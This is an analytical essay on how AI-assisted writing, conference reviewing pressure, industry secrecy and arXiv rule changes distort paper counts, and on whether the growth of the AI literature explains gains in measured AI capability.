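Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, many researchers have used language models to draft or polish their papers. Few disclose this in print, so others estimate how common it is from the papers' vocabulary. Language models overuse certain words, and a sudden rise in those words across thousands of papers is evidence that researchers are using the models, even when no one can tell which papers they used them for.

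*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) sets out the calculation. Let q be the share of papers that contain a marker word, p the share that would contain it if people wrote everything themselves, and m the share among papers written with a model's help. If β is the proportion of papers written with such help, then

q = (1 − β)p + βm, so β = (q − p) / (m − p)

Nobody knows what share of AI-assisted abstracts contain the word "these" (m), but it cannot be more than 1. Setting m to 1 gives the smallest possible value of β, the share of abstracts written with help from a model, which is (q − p) / (1 − p). In December 2025, 50% of biomedical abstracts contained "these" (q), whereas the earlier trend implied 33% (p). At least 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%, of the abstracts therefore had help from a model. The true figure could be much higher, since plenty of AI-assisted abstracts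 don't contain "these".

The estimate depends on p, which is extrapolated. People may also pick up a model's characteristic words from reading and use them unaided, which would make the estimate too high.

*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) gives a broader but cruder estimate, covering all disciplines. It assumes that use of a group of marker words would have kept growing through 2024 at its fastest yearly rate between 2017 and 2022, and counts any 2024 papers above that level as a surplus. For papers with at least two of eight marker words, the surplus was about 730,000, or just over 12% of the world's output. An earlier study using the same method put the 2023 figure between 1.15% and 1.63%.

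*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) used word frequencies to look for the use of large language models in 1.12 million papers from January 2020 to September 2024. It found the highest and fastest-growing use in computer science, and much less evidence of use in mathematics. Use also seemed more common among first authors who often posted preprints.

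Marker words for AI-written text go out of date, however. Bekkerman and colleagues tested 14,484 common words and found 796 whose use surged after 2022. Another 71 rose and then fell, including "delve", which was rare before 2023, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025. AI companies had updated their models, and authors had learned to avoid the word. An analyst who tracked only "delve" would wrongly conclude that researchers were using AI less.

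### Does AI make researchers more prolific?

Widespread use of large language models doesn't by itself mean more papers, since researchers might spend the time they save on something else. The best-known attempt to measure the effect is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang et al., *Science*, 2025). It covers 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (mainly for the social sciences).

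The researchers built a detector for text written with language models by comparing the words in abstracts from before 2023 with those in GPT-3.5's rewrites of them. They assumed that each author adopted language models at the time of their first flagged paper, and compared the author's monthly output before and after with that of similar authors who had no flagged papers. Adopters posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. On arXiv, the gain was 43% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, against 24% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This is what one would expect if the models mainly save people the effort of writing in a second language.

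Kusumegi and colleagues left the core AI categories out of the arXiv figure to separate the effect of the tools from the boom in AI research. The figure is therefore only indirect evidence about machine-learning papers.

The dating method also has a flaw, which Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, explain. If the detector flags each paper with probability p, the chance that it flags at least one of the n papers an author posts in a month is

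1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.15, the chance that at least one paper is flagged is 15% in a month with one paper and 39% in a month with three, so authors tend to "adopt" in a busy month. More importantly, no paper in the month before adoption can have been flagged, so that month is unusually quiet. If an author's monthly output follows a Poisson distribution, the average for that month is 1 − p times its normal value. Output then returns to normal, which appears as a rise of 1/(1 − p) − 1, or about 18%, even if the detector is useless and the models have no effect.

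Renault and colleagues then repeated the analysis on arXiv data with flags that had nothing to do with AI. Their version of the original study gave a rise in output of about 43%. Flagging papers that contained "data", "paper" or "find" gave 45%, and flagging papers at random gave 35%. When they ran the AI detector on papers from before ChatGPT, output still seemed to rise by 12%.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) reply in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* that the flaw is real but explains only part of the result. The size of the false rise depends on how often papers are flagged, so they compared their detector with random flags set to the same rate. Adopters' output was still 13% to 20% higher than the random flags would produce. They also identified adopters from papers posted in 2023 and compared their output in the first half of 2024 with the first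 half of 2022, which left out the flagged month. Output rose by 17% or 25%, depending on how strict the detector was, and did not rise in a test on data from before ChatGPT. But this comparison has no control group, so it would include any general rise in submissions between 2022 and 2024. Their most cautious design, in which the control group includes authors who adopted later, gives a rise of about 7%.

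The original 36% is therefore probably too high. An increase of 7% to 25% is more plausible for arXiv authors outside AI up to mid-2024, and the tools may not have caused even that. People who are about to become more productive may also be quicker to try new software, and Kusumegi and colleagues make no causal claim. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of this research, cites another study that links adoption to 15% higher output in 2023 and 36% in 2024, but that study also infers adoption from the text of papers.

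Such gains could explain only part of the growth of the literature. Computer science papers on arXiv increased by 96% between 2021 and 2025. If half of all authors had adopted the tools and gained 7%, the total would have risen by only 3.5%. Even if every author had gained the full 36%, this would account for less than half of the growth. Li and colleagues' figures support this. When they shared the credit for each paper among its authors, the increase in the number of authors accounted for 99% of the growth in papers from 2022 to 2025. When they counted only first authors, it accounted for 91%.

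This doesn't rule out a larger role for AI. The estimates of individual gains are based on tools available before mid-2024, which did little more than help with the writing, while current systems can also run experiments and analyse data. The identity also doesn't show why there are more authors. If a language model helps someone finish a first paper they would otherwise have abandoned, that paper appears in the data as growth in the number of authors.

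### Papers produced mostly by AI

AI systems can now do most of the work on a paper, as one did for Contaldi's study of arXiv submissions. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts that one of its systems had produced. That is about 9% of the number of mathematics papers without a computer science listing that arXiv received in September 2026. Whether the manuscripts affect a particular count depends on where they appear and whether a database classifies them as papers.

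Work of this kind could multiply the number of papers without any growth in the number of authors. Until now, fractional output per author has stayed near half a paper a year because research takes time, but that could change if a small team can produce hundreds of manuscripts.

There appears to be no reliable count of papers written by language models. Word frequencies can't distinguish a paper that a model wrote from one that it only polished, and other evidence identifies only authors who didn't check the model's output. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv may suspend authors for a year if their papers contain unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. ICLR (2026) also searched submissions for nonexistent references.

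### The load on reviewers

Every conference submission needs several reviewers, whether it is new, resubmitted or written by a machine. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, an average of 18% a year. The 2025 fact sheet lists 21,921 technical reviewers, about one for each submission. If each paper received four reviews, each reviewer would have to write about four.

ICLR has grown even faster. It received 7,243 submissions for 2024, and *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, by a forum user called root, puts the total for 2026 at 19,797. That figure is unofficial, but it is consistent with the 5,355 papers ICLR accepted, which would be 27% of submissions.

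Authors could handle this load themselves if they were all qualified to review, but many of the new ones aren't. Li and colleagues found that submissions to ICLR grew 23.9-fold between 2017 and 2025, while the number of people submitting grew 25-fold. If every author reviewed, each would have slightly less to do than in 2017. But ICLR's organisers write that much of the recent rise in submissions across machine-learning conferences comes from papers with no author who can review. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of submissions, or nearly 4,000 papers based on the forum's total, had no author on the final list of reviewers and organisers.

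This is consistent with the finding that most newcomers to arXiv have published before. A cardiologist with 30 papers in medical journals may still be unable to judge a proof about neural networks.

AI-assisted writing also makes reviewing harder. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) found that more complex writing went with better reviews at ICLR 2024 for papers without signs of AI use, but with worse reviews for AI-assisted papers. Reviewers can therefore no longer use polished prose as a quick sign of careful work. Some reviewers also use AI, and ICLR's organisers had to flag reviews that a language model had probably written.

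Conferences have responded with reviewing requirements and limits on submissions. ICML 2026 required most authors with four or more submissions to serve as reviewers. ICLR 2027 limits each author to 20 papers, of which only one can have no eligible reviewer among its authors. If authors exceed either limit, the organisers will reject the surplus papers at random.

### How new rules change later counts

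arXiv has tightened its rules too. Its notice *Attention Authors* (2025), dated 31 October, states that the computer science section will consider review articles (surveys of existing research) and position papers (which argue for a view) only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* explains that moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion. The rule doesn't affect papers that report new results. 404 Media at first gave the impression that arXiv had stopped taking any computer science paper still under review, and later corrected its story.

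Language models had made surveys quick to write, and arXiv was receiving hundreds of them a month. If the rule kept out 400 papers a month, that would be 4,800 a year, equal to about 3.5% of the computer science articles posted in 2025.

A rule like this lowers the number of papers permanently but the growth rate only briefly. Suppose a category has 10,000 papers one year and, without the rule, would grow by 20% a year, to 12,000 and then 14,400. If the rule removes 4% of the papers from the second year onwards, the counts become 11,520 and 13,824. Measured growth drops to 15% for one year and then returns to 20%. An analyst who didn't know about the rule could easily mistake that year for a slowdown in research. Some of the missing surveys will also appear at a later date, once a journal has accepted them.

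Since January 2026, first-time authors have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). Until then, an email address from a university or research institute was enough. This rule could matter more, because two-thirds of the computer science authors active in 2025 had joined since 2021. It affects experienced researchers from other fields as well as beginners. Another rule requires an English version of every paper, but only about 1% of submissions are in other languages, according to Physics Today.

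These rules have not visibly reduced submissions so far. Computer science submissions grew faster in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, though they might have grown even faster without the rules. arXiv's October limit on new papers per submitter is too recent to judge.

Restrictions can also move papers elsewhere. A survey that arXiv turns away may appear on another preprint server, where OpenAlex can still index it, so arXiv's count falls while the broader total stays the same. A team could avoid ICLR's limit on papers without a qualified reviewer by adding an experienced colleague as an author. That would increase both authors per paper and papers per author without changing the number of papers.

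## How much AI research never appears as a paper?

Paper counts leave out unpublished research, and the companies behind today's leading AI systems now disclose much less about how they build them. No one can count the missing work directly, but comparing the organisations that build leading systems with those that write the papers shows that by 2025 they were largely different groups.

### Who builds the models and who writes the papers

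Stanford HAI's AI Index gets its data on leading systems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a list of "notable models". A model qualifies if it advances the state of the art, has historical importance or attracts many citations. In the 2026 edition, companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models from 2025. Universities alone produced one, companies and universities together produced five, and other organisations produced two. Academia, however, produced 68.1% of AI papers in 2024. Industry produced 11.5%, and most of the rest came from government institutions and nonprofits.

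This contrast doesn't measure how much research is hidden. Eastwood, describing a study in *Science*, explains that companies have far more computing power and data than universities, so they would build most of the leading models even if they published everything. And if a company uses a method that a university group invented, the model counts only for the company. But the contrast does mean that the people who know most about how leading systems work write a small part of the literature.

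Both sets of figures are uncertain. Epoch AI keeps adding models to its list, including old ones. The 2026 edition used a copy of the list from 12 February 2026, which had 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025. The web version of the same chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), gives 59 and 35. The number of notable models seems to have fallen from 119 in 2023 to 95 in 2025, but later additions could remove much of that fall.

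The shares of papers exclude those whose authors' affiliations are unknown. If these are as common as papers with no known country, they make up 39% of the total. If a quarter of them came from companies, industry's true share would be about 17%. Company reports are especially likely to be left out, because some list a group as the author instead of individuals with affiliations.

The 2025 edition put industry's share at 7.1% and academia's at 84.9% for 2023. Academia's share can't have fallen 17 percentage points in a year, so the rise in industry's share to 11.5% probably reflects a change in the data.

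### Fewer company papers among the most cited

Stanford HAI also lists each year's 100 most-cited AI papers. This table's figures for 2021 to 2023 come from Stanford HAI's 2025 edition, and those for 2024 come from the 2026 edition.

| Papers in the top 100 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry alone | 17 | 19 | 7 | 6 |
| Industry and academia together | 31 | 35 | 25 | – |
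| Academia alone | 34 | 27 | 42 | – |
| At least one Google author | 15 | 20 | 8 | 7 |

The six industry papers for 2024 must exclude joint work, since Google alone had authors on seven of the 100. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that such partnerships have expanded notably since about 2010, so joint papers should be counted too. Including them gives 54 papers for 2022 and 32 for 2023, which is still a large fall but proportionally smaller than the fall from 19 to 7 for industry papers alone.

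Chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Companies alone had 36 papers on the lists for 2021 and 2022 and 13 on the next two lists. The drop of 23 is more than three times its standard error of 7.

Conference data also show a decline, but it began earlier. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. Coakley and colleagues write that the number of industry papers has declined, but their chart shows only the share. The conferences published 82% more papers in 2024 than in 2021, so the number would have fallen only if the share had dropped by more than 45%.

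In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) looked at funding instead. The share of papers at ten top conferences that acknowledged money from a company rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These are minimum figures because they count only the funding that authors acknowledged. They also omit NeurIPS, which supplied a third of the papers in Coakley and colleagues' data but was missing from the version of Scopus that Gnewuch and Ruas used.

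### What companies publish instead

Companies announce much of their work in formats other than papers. A technical report describes a model and its test results, usually without peer review. A system card or model card describes what a model can do, how the developer tested it and what risks the tests revealed. A blog post may contain a substantial research result or little more than advertising. Gnewuch and Ruas write that OpenAI, Hugging Face and Mistral publish mostly through their own channels.

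Whether a count includes this work depends on where the company puts it:

| Output | arXiv | Scopus | OpenAlex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference paper | if the authors post it | if Scopus covers the conference | yes |
| Technical report posted on arXiv | yes | generally not | yes |
| System card on a company website | no | no | usually not |
| Company blog post | no | no | usually not |
| Method used only inside the company | no | no | no |

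Epoch AI can list a model that has no paper, which is one reason companies do so much better in counts of models than in counts of papers.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, Meta's on Llama 2 and Google's on PaLM-E were all among the most-cited AI papers of 2023. So a company that replaces conference papers with technical reports can still have work among the 100 most cited, if it posts the reports where databases index them.

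A technical report counts as one paper no matter how little it discloses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer reveal the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model), the amount of training data or the training time for several of their largest systems. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models from 2025 and released it as open source for only four. In 2020, they withheld it about as often as they released it as open source.

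Published papers, by contrast, have become more open. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of experimental papers with a link to code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. Since 2018, papers with company authors have generally documented their experiments better than purely academic ones. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the work companies still send to conferences may be essentially academic research, with little commercial value to protect. If so, published papers have become more open partly because companies no longer publish their sensitive work.

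Stanford University (2025) reports a similar decline in disclosure in its Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies out of 100. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Not all of the drop is due to greater secrecy, because the criteria also changed and four low-scoring companies joined the index. But Meta did disclose less, releasing no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4.

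System cards can also appear late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Fortune (2025) later reported that a six-page card followed three weeks after the model's public preview. OpenAI's card for its Deep Research system was also weeks late.

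### Changes in publication policy

In the 2010s, technology companies recruited academics partly by promising that they could continue to publish. Semafor reports that after ChatGPT's release, leading AI companies began asking employees to keep their results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing.

The most detailed account concerns Google DeepMind. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the company had made it harder to publish research. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the report. "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher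 said of Google's earlier work, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now".

Researchers also said the company had held back work that made Google's models look weak or exposed flaws in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. These accounts all rely on the same Financial Times report, so they don't confirm each other.

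A six-month embargo lowers yearly paper counts only temporarily. Suppose a laboratory finishes ten sensitive papers a month and used to release them immediately. If the embargo starts in January, the laboratory publishes 60 of them that year instead of 120, then returns to 120 a year, with each paper appearing six months late. The count would stay lower only if some papers never came out, which the extra approvals could cause.

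The rules may also affect where researchers work. Fortune (2026) reports, using data from Zeki, that DeepMind lost more staff to rivals as its rules tightened. A quarter of those who left DeepMind over 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the company less attractive, but the timing alone is weak evidence because rivals were also competing hard for the same people.

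### Secrecy or something else?

Companies had 19 papers in the top 100 in 2022 and seven in 2023. They could have fewer because they publish less, because they have moved to formats that databases miss, because their recent papers have yet to collect citations, or because academics now study different things. Growth in the academic literature explains little of the drop. The total number of AI papers rose by about a fifth in 2023, so if companies had written as many papers as in 2022, with the same chance of success relative to everyone else, they would still have had about 16 in the top 100.

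Citation delay also looks like a weak explanation. Each list contains papers from a single year, so a delay lowers industry's count only if company papers take longer than others to attract citations. A company's report on a famous product is more likely to attract them sooner. The 2025 and 2026 editions give the same industry figures for 2021 and 2022, and the same American and Chinese figures for 2023. These figures may match because Stanford HAI partly reused its old lists, although the American figure for 2022 did change, from 59 to 58. A better test would count citations exactly two years after each paper appeared.

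*Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reviews studies that found AI research, especially by companies, has narrowed to fewer tasks and methods. Academics who can't afford to train a leading model may instead test existing models or apply them to new problems, and papers on this work can be highly cited.

Industry's count of top papers could fall because the mix of subjects changed, even if companies' share within each subject stayed the same. Suppose companies write 30% of the top papers on building models and 5% of those on testing and applying them. If 60 of the top 100 papers are about building models and 40 are about testing and applying them, companies have 20 papers on the list. If the split changes to 20 and 80, they have ten. Classifying the papers in each year's top 100 by subject would show whether the mix has changed in this way.

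Secrecy and a move to other formats are the hardest to tell apart, because both reduce the number of papers. An analyst would need to follow a fixed group of companies and collect everything they release, including system cards and blog posts. A starting point is a study described by Roughly Daily, in which researchers identified 317 AI "unicorns" (start-ups valued at over a billion dollars) and searched for publications with a company researcher as first or last author. Extending the search to company websites would show whether total output had fallen or only moved. The analyst would also have to check how much each document reveals, since ten blog posts may contain less usable detail than one paper.

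The existing evidence suggests that companies have both moved research into other formats and disclosed less of it. Publications in these formats often leave out code, parameter counts and training details, so they reveal less than a full research paper would. Competition after ChatGPT is unlikely to be the whole cause, because industry's share of conference papers had already peaked by 2021, before ChatGPT came out.

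### How counts can rise while less is visible

The number of papers depends on both the amount of research and the share of it that researchers publish. If research grows by 20% a year while the published share shrinks by 5% a year, the number of papers grows by only 14%. Falling recall also makes paper counts understate growth, but a better classifier can't recover research that was never written up as a paper. If companies published a growing share of their work in the 2010s, paper counts from that period overstate how fast research grew.

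The error is much larger for frontier research, meaning the work behind the most capable systems, because it is a small part of the total. In this invented example, each published project produces one paper, and researchers outside the frontier publish everything:

| | Year 0 | Year 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier projects | 1,000 | 3,000 | +200% |
| Frontier papers | 600 | 300 | −50% |
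| Other papers | 9,400 | 18,700 | +99% |
| All papers | 10,000 | 19,000 | +90% |

The total number of papers nearly doubles, which is close to the true 109% growth in research. Frontier research triples, but an analyst who counted only frontier papers would conclude that it had halved.

The leading companies have also stopped reporting the size of their models. The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but this is weak evidence that models stopped growing. Epoch AI can estimate the computing power used in training from other evidence, such as the hardware, and those estimates have continued to rise.

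## Do more papers mean faster progress in AI capabilities?

The AI literature and the abilities of AI systems have both grown quickly, but there is little evidence that the number of papers determines how fast those abilities improve. The computing power behind leading models has grown much faster than the literature, and most of the measured improvement in training methods comes from a few innovations. Papers still matter, because those innovations first appeared in papers and drew on earlier research. But nobody can infer from a 10% rise in the number of papers how much more capable AI systems have become.

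### Two measures of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a system's scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. A single benchmark stops being useful once the best systems score nearly 100%. Epoch AI therefore fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark that relates a system's general ability to its expected score, and estimates all the abilities and curves together. The scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

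The best score rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 162.5 in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI describes the trend as a straight line rising 14 points a year. The 90% confidence interval for Claude Fable 5's score runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is nearly three months of progress in either direction. Developers can also tune their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which inflates their scores.

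METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a scale based on human working time. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a human expert takes. METR times experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve for its chance of success. The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

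where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the system has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR can't give a more exact estimate because its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

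A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a system can do two days of a professional's job. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its human testers lacked the background knowledge an employee builds up. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made the measured trend steeper, although the models hadn't changed. Similarly, if a classifier used to count papers finds a changing share of the relevant ones over time, the measured growth will differ from the actual growth.

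The forum user ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but including failed human attempts raised individual horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to better engineers. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows.

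In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) called their update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential gains on tasks that a computer can check. Models did less well on work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

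Choosing a research question takes the same kind of judgement, so a rising horizon may overstate progress on research itself. Naam makes a similar objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI's staff use its models. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that the models could handle with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. The data cover only a few months at one company, but the tasks are real.

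### Computing power has grown much faster

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) estimated it for more than 120 important models. Training compute doubled about every 20 months before deep learning, and about every six months from around 2010. Amodei and Hernandez had earlier estimated a doubling time of 3.4 months, but they used only about 15 models. Epoch AI later estimated that training compute for leading models grew by a factor of four to five each year.

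These estimates are rough, partly because developers often don't say what hardware they used. The 2022 study also states that training compute had grown 10-billion-fold since 2010, but doubling every six months for 12 years gives only about 17-million-fold growth. The larger figure may compare a very small early model with a very large recent one.

| Quantity | Multiplies each year by |
|---|---|
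| AI papers in Stanford HAI's count | 1.09 |
| Papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 1.29 |
| Training compute of leading models | 4 to 5 |
| Time horizon, doubling every seven months | 3.3 |
| Time horizon, doubling every four months | 8 |

The three conferences accepted 4.5 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. Over six years, training compute that grows four to five times a year increases by a factor of between 4,000 and 16,000. Estimating the literature's share of recent progress therefore requires first estimating how much progress the same methods would have produced on bigger computers.

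### Why two rising curves prove little

Any two quantities that grow steadily will be almost perfectly correlated, even if they are unrelated. If the number of papers grows by a constant percentage each year, its logarithm rises in a straight line. The ECI has also risen in roughly a straight line since September 2024. Two rising straight lines have a correlation of exactly 1, so the logarithm of the paper count would correlate closely with the ECI even if publishing more papers had no effect on capabilities.

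Taking such a correlation literally gives absurd results. Conference papers double every 2.75 years, during which the ECI rises by about 38 points, so doubling the literature would seem to raise the ECI by 38 points. Papers in Stanford HAI's count double every 8.2 years, so by the same reasoning a doubling would raise it by 115 points. For comparison, the ECI rose by about 36 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5.

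Advances in AI capabilities may also lead to more papers. ChatGPT's success brought money and newcomers into the field, and about two-thirds of the people who posted computer science papers on arXiv in 2025 had joined since 2021. New models also prompt papers that test them, apply them or try to break them. Investment likely increases both capabilities and the number of papers, because it pays for computers and researchers.

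A change of pace is more informative than a steady trend, because if more papers caused faster progress, progress should speed up some time after the growth in papers does. Epoch AI found that the ECI's growth rate rose by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. In Stanford HAI's count, the number of papers grew by 20% in 2023 but only 6% in 2024, which could fit the idea that the surge in papers led to the surge in capability a few months later.

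Growth in arXiv's language category, by contrast, slowed in early 2024, at about the time the ECI, which mostly ranks language models, sped up. Authors may have begun to list language-model papers under other categories, so this isn't strong evidence that papers have no effect. But with only one change of pace in each series, an analyst who is free to choose the paper count and the delay between papers and progress can support almost any conclusion.

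There is also a more direct explanation for the speed-up. Epoch AI notes that it roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. The best models without this kind of reasoning improved by only 6 points a year.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's larger set of tasks, argues that this fast growth is temporary. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold while raising its total training compute by only 9%. Once reinforcement learning takes half of the total, another tenfold increase would make the total 5.5 times as large. The post therefore predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027. If this is right, capability growth could slow while the number of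 papers kept rising.

### Research productivity

Economists have a way to compare progress with the effort behind it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, use the ratio

research productivity = rate of progress / research effort

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. The doubling stayed steady for decades, but by the 2010s it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chip-making fell by about 7% a year.

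The same calculation can be applied to AI, with the number of papers as a proxy for effort. Suppose AI progresses at a constant rate, as the ECI's straight line suggests. If the number of papers grows by 29% a year, as at the three conferences, each year's productivity (progress per paper) is 1/1.29, or 0.775, of the previous year's, a fall of 22%. If it grows by 8.8% a year, as in Stanford HAI's count, the ratio is 1/1.088, or 0.919, and productivity falls by 8%.

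These two results contain no information about AI research beyond the growth in papers. If progress is held fixed, productivity halves in exactly the time it takes the number of papers to double, so the choice of which papers to count determines the result.

The disagreement gets worse when progress is allowed to vary. The next table compares 2023, before progress sped up, with 2025, after it did. Conference papers grew by 85% over those two years, and growth of 8.8% a year would have raised Stanford HAI's count by 18%. For progress, the table uses Epoch AI's two estimates of the speed-up, 90% on the ECI and 40% on the time horizon.

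| Change in productivity over two years | Conference papers as effort | Stanford HAI's count as effort |
|---|---|---|
| Progress measured by the ECI | +3% | +60% |
| Progress measured by the time horizon | −24% | +18% |

So research productivity fell by a quarter, stayed about the same, or rose by more than half, depending on two choices that an analyst could defend either way.

The choice of units for capability matters even more. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, the number of doublings per year is constant, so productivity per conference paper, measured in doublings, falls by 22% a year. But the number of hours added to the horizon more than triples each year, so productivity measured in hours rises about 2.5-fold a year. Bloom and colleagues treat steady percentage growth as constant progress, which favours counting doublings, but this is a convention and doesn't prove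 that each doubling is an equal step.

In METR's data, the steps are unequal. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If horizons kept doubling at a steady rate through both ranges, progress would have been speeding up, and a productivity figure based on doublings would miss this.

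### Are papers a measure of effort at all?

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing spending on research by the wage of a skilled worker, which gives an effective number of researchers. Papers are an output of research, so counting them as effort mistakes an output for an input. Counting them as output instead makes a large difference, because productivity then appears to have declined only mildly. With credit split equally among co-authors, the number of papers per computer scientist on arXiv fell by only about 1% a year between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025.

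Neither version includes companies' unpublished research effort, some of which now comes from AI systems. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a METR report from November 2026 on research inside Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.) METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI systems doing research probably accounted for most of the increase. If so, a leading company's research effort can rise sharply without more researchers or papers.

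Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, including its analysis of what might hold progress back, so outsiders can't fully check the report. Soon afterwards, Anthropic decided that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model hadn't crossed the company's own threshold for this kind of acceleration. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi rejects that judgement as incompatible with METR's figures.

Publicly released models may be improving faster too. The best ECI score among them rose by 13 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025 and by 18 points a year from then until June 2026. But the uncertainty in the scores at either end of the second period amounts to more than 5 points a year, so the difference could easily be noise.

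### Do large fields make slower progress?

More papers could even slow a field down, because nobody can read them all. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, tested this idea using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. Within each subject, citations in years with more papers went disproportionately to papers that were already highly cited, and the list of the most-cited papers changed less from one year to the next.

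In electrical and electronic engineering, one of Chu and Evans's examples, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. Chu and Evans suggest that readers who face too many new papers fall back on the ones everybody knows, and that reviewers understand new work by relating it to those same papers. A new idea then has trouble gaining an audience gradually, because newer papers arrive before many people have noticed it.

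If this applies to machine learning, the extra papers add little because few people read them. But citations measure attention, and researchers can have good reasons to keep citing an old paper. Thousands of them cite the same optimisation method each year because they use it to train their models. A field that had settled on good tools would look as ossified in this data as one that was ignoring good new ideas.

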